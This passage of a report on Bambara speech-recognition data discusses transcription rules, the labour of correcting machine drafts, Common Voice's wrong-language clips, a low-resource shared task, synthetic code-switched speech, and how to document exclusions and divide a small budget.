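| As transcribed | `ba bɛ kɛlɛ la, [CHEVAUCHEMENT] __voilà__ o kɔni ka di ye __donc__ jamana` |
| Normalised | `ba bɛ kɛlɛ la [tag] voilà o kɔni ka di ye donc jamana` |

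The software removed the comma and the underscores and replaced the overlap tag with a general one. Both French words survived. (Kunkado's own tags have angle brackets.)

It makes sense to keep a verbatim transcript, with every word and tag, and to generate a simpler version for each use. Software can always simplify a verbatim transcript, but restoring the lost detail requires listening to the recording again. A team training on 30 hours of speech might merge all the tags, while a team with 3,000 hours might keep them. Whoever builds the recogniser, rather than the transcribers, can then decide how much detail it should learn.

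### The cost of correcting an hour of Bambara

RobotsMali has published three figures for the labour involved, all for people correcting machine-made drafts:

| Speech | Model that wrote the drafts | Audio corrected | Work per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, earlier study | v0 | 53.6 hours | 36 hours |
| Radio (Kunkado) | v0 | 39.3 hours | 32 hours |
| Curated, later work | v2 | 45 hours | 17 hours |

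The last figure, 36, assumes that all ten transcribers worked eight-hour days. A total of "approximately 800 hours" of work would put it closer to 18. An earlier project transcribing full-length recordings of griots took about 60 hours of work per hour of audio.

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because their drafts came from the same model. Radio speech took slightly less work than curated speech. This is surprising because transcribers in the cost study told Diarra and colleagues that noisy or strongly accented recordings were harder. The Kunkado team suggests that digits and more flexible spelling saved time. The rule for French may also have helped. Transcribers who went to school in French know how to spell *parce que*, but under the curated rules they had to judge the pronunciation and look the word up in a Bambara dictionary.

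The clips also differ in length, averaging 4.9 seconds in Kunkado and 2.2 in the earlier study. An hour of radio therefore has about 730 clips to open, play and save, compared with about 1,640 in an hour of the earlier study's audio. The radio team was also smaller, with seven people, and may have been more practised. Because of these differences, the figures can't isolate how much work natural speech adds. They do show that correcting mixed, noisy speech under suitable rules need not take more work than correcting curated speech.

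The drafts for the third row came from v2, which was far better than v0 on curated speech but barely better on radio, so they probably saved the Kunkado team little time. The difference between the second and third rows therefore doesn't show that natural speech takes twice as much labour. Drafts from v3, which was also trained on radio, might save more time, but nobody has published how much labour it takes to correct v3's drafts of radio speech.

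### When looser rules go wrong

*SpS. Questions and Problems in English Dataset*, a thread on the Common Voice forum, shows that a project that invites free speech without enough checks can end up with recordings in the wrong language. A volunteer downloaded the English Spontaneous Speech dataset and listed 44 transcripts with no English letters, most of them in Japanese. Ten were in the test set, where they would raise any English recogniser's error rate. Seven of the ten came from one contributor, who had apparently translated the questions into Japanese and read them out instead of answering.

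The guidelines didn't say what to do with such clips, so some volunteers reported them, some wrote a tag with the name of the language, and others transcribed them in that language. Volunteers had also approved Japanese prompts, including the statement "I like volleyball".

A member of the Common Voice team explained that the website defaulted to English, so people who meant to record another language ended up in the English project. The team had used Whisper to find and remove many of the clips, but had left out a check for foreign scripts. It couldn't reliably remove all of these contributors' recordings, because early contributors got a new identifier on every visit. The new identifiers could also cause one person's voice to appear in both the training and test data as two speakers. The team decided to take the dataset down.

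These failures don't justify excluding code-switching, because guidelines can easily rule out answers entirely in the wrong language while allowing a Bambara sentence with a French noun. Automatic checks are worse at making this distinction. A script check would catch Japanese in an English dataset but miss a clip entirely in French in a Bambara dataset, since both languages use Latin letters. In an Amharic dataset, it would flag ordinary sentences that contain an English name.

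For its shared task, a competition to build recognisers for spontaneous speech, Mozilla Common Voice (2025) released training data for 21 languages, including Scots, Konzo and Toba Qom. There are about 10 to 13 checked hours and 10 to 29 speakers for each language it describes. Entrants also had to transcribe five languages for which the organisers supplied no training data. The organisers removed marks for hesitations and unintelligible speech from the test transcripts, so entrants didn't have to predict them.

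In *Shared Task*, Ivanov released the models that won three of the four tracks, all fine-tuned from versions of MMS. Rafkin, DeGenaro and Yang (2026), in *Task Arithmetic with Support Languages for Low-Resource ASR*, entered with Whisper. They trained one model on the target language and another on related languages, then added to the first a fraction of what the second had learned. On development data, this lowered the smallest Whisper model's WER by 3.5 points on average, but the organisers' MMS baseline beat most of the team's systems.

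Whisper did poorly partly because the answers were long. The model processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, so Rafkin and colleagues cut off longer recordings but kept their full transcripts, which trained the model to output words that weren't in the audio. The 411 Papantla Totonac clips average about 96 seconds, so the cut would have removed more than half of the audio in that language. Scots answers average a minute. A project that lets people talk freely therefore has to plan how to divide long answers, or some users will discard much of what it collected.

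Ivanov's model page gives no error rates, and Rafkin and colleagues report only development results. The task shows that MMS was a better starting point than Whisper for these languages, but not how accurate the best systems were.

### Can synthetic speech fill the gap?

Software can also produce mixed speech by generating sentences that combine two languages and reading them aloud in a synthetic voice. Diarra and colleagues cite an estimate that synthetic voice data in Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa can cost less than 1% as much as human recordings.

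Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CS-YODAS*, compared synthetic code-switching with the natural kind. They searched YouTube transcripts in seven languages, including Arabic, French and Hindi, for sentences that mix languages. A language model made a first selection, but human judges confirmed only 18% of a sample, because names, similar words and transcription errors looked like switches. After the researchers gave the model the judges' answers as examples, 70% of its selections were right. The dataset has 313 hours, but most of that is context around the switches. The mixed segments total 37 hours, of which 28.5 are mainly French.

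The team then trained two systems to identify which language or pair of languages a clip contains:

| Test recordings | Trained without CS-YODAS | Trained with CS-YODAS |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic mixed speech (two sets) | 99.7% and 99.9% | 99.5% and 99.8% |
| People reading French–English sentences | 0% | 51.1% |
| People reading Hindi–English sentences | 0% | 19.3% |
| People reading Chinese–English sentences | 0% | 0.3% |
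| Arabic, Japanese or Russian with English | 0% | 0% |

Natural recordings helped only when there were more than five hours of mixed speech. Yan and colleagues conclude that synthetic data cannot yet replace natural recordings.

Unnatural switching is a reasonable explanation for the zeros, but there may be a simpler one. In the first system's training data, every mixed clip had a synthetic voice and every single-language clip had a human one. The system could have scored well by classifying all synthetic voices as mixed speech, and would then fail when a person read a mixed sentence. Adding synthetic clips in one language would test this.

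The synthetic sentences seem unnatural in other ways. About twice as many of their English words are function words, such as "the" and "of", and they have no conversational words such as "yeah" or "well". The experiment is at best indirect evidence about Bambara. It tested identification rather than transcription, its human test recordings were of people reading aloud, and none of its languages is short of text. Finding mixed Bambara in the same way would need transcripts and a language model that works well in Bambara. Synthetic speech may still be a useful addition to training data, but it makes a poor test set because it contains only the kinds of mixing its makers thought of.

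### Stating what a dataset leaves out

Documentation usually covers the speech in a dataset, and sometimes the people, but seldom the speech that never got in. Diarra and colleagues publish enough about the curated Bambara dataset to reconstruct much of this:

| Stage | Hours remaining | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 626 | – |
| Processed | 612 | 14 hours, with no reason given |
| After voice detection | 423 | Silence, inaudible speech and any speech the detector missed |
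| After setting short clips aside | 371 | 52 hours of clips under a second, which have machine transcripts only |
| Corrected by people | 159 | 212 hours that have machine transcripts only |

They also disclose the limits on French and on region, but they don't report how many French words were replaced with tags, which a search of the transcripts would show. The French that speakers avoided because of the instruction is harder to count, but a team could estimate it by recording a few dozen speakers with and without the instruction and publishing the difference.

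Datasets of everyday speech also need a record of what was removed. Kunkado's stations supplied about 300 hours of recordings, and the release has 161. The team split the recordings wherever the sound stayed quiet for 0.6 seconds, and kept only segments between 0.6 and 45 seconds long. A heated discussion, or talk over music, might run for more than 45 seconds without such a pause, so this step could have removed some of the liveliest speech. The paper doesn't break down the missing hours.

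A useful statement of exclusions would give:

- what speakers heard about language, topic, noise and length before recording
- the hours and number of speakers lost at each step, with the reason, and by age, gender and region where the project knows them
- every kind of word or sound that transcribers replaced with a tag, and how often
- the share of words in other languages
- who gave permission, and for what

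Most of this takes little work if the team keeps a log from the start. Rejected recordings are also worth keeping, if the speakers agree, so that a later team can check whether the curation rules rejected some people's recordings more often than others'.

### Dividing a small budget

Nobody seems to have tested how a small project should divide its money between curated and everyday speech. The Bambara results suggest starting with mostly curated training data, since the best model was trained first on curated speech and then on radio. They also suggest paying for a test set of everyday speech before anything else, because a curated test set can exaggerate progress.

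Suppose a team can afford 1,000 hours of transcription work at the Bambara rates, with 36 hours per hour of curated speech and 32 per hour of everyday speech:

| Use | Work | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday test set, with a full second check | 200 hours | 3 hours |
| Curated training data | 600 hours | 17 hours |
| Reserve, to spend after the first test | 200 hours | about 6 hours |

Three hours is enough for two and a half minutes from each of 70 people. They could be split into two groups of 35, the size needed, by the earlier calculation, to detect a ten-point gap. The speakers should resemble the future users, talk as they normally would and appear nowhere in the training data. A radio archive would be cheaper to use, but its speakers might not meet these conditions.

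If the first model does nearly as well on the everyday test as on curated speech, the team can use the six hours held in reserve for more curated recordings. If it does much worse, the transcripts will show whether French, noise or overlapping voices cause most of the errors, and the team can use those hours for that kind of speech.
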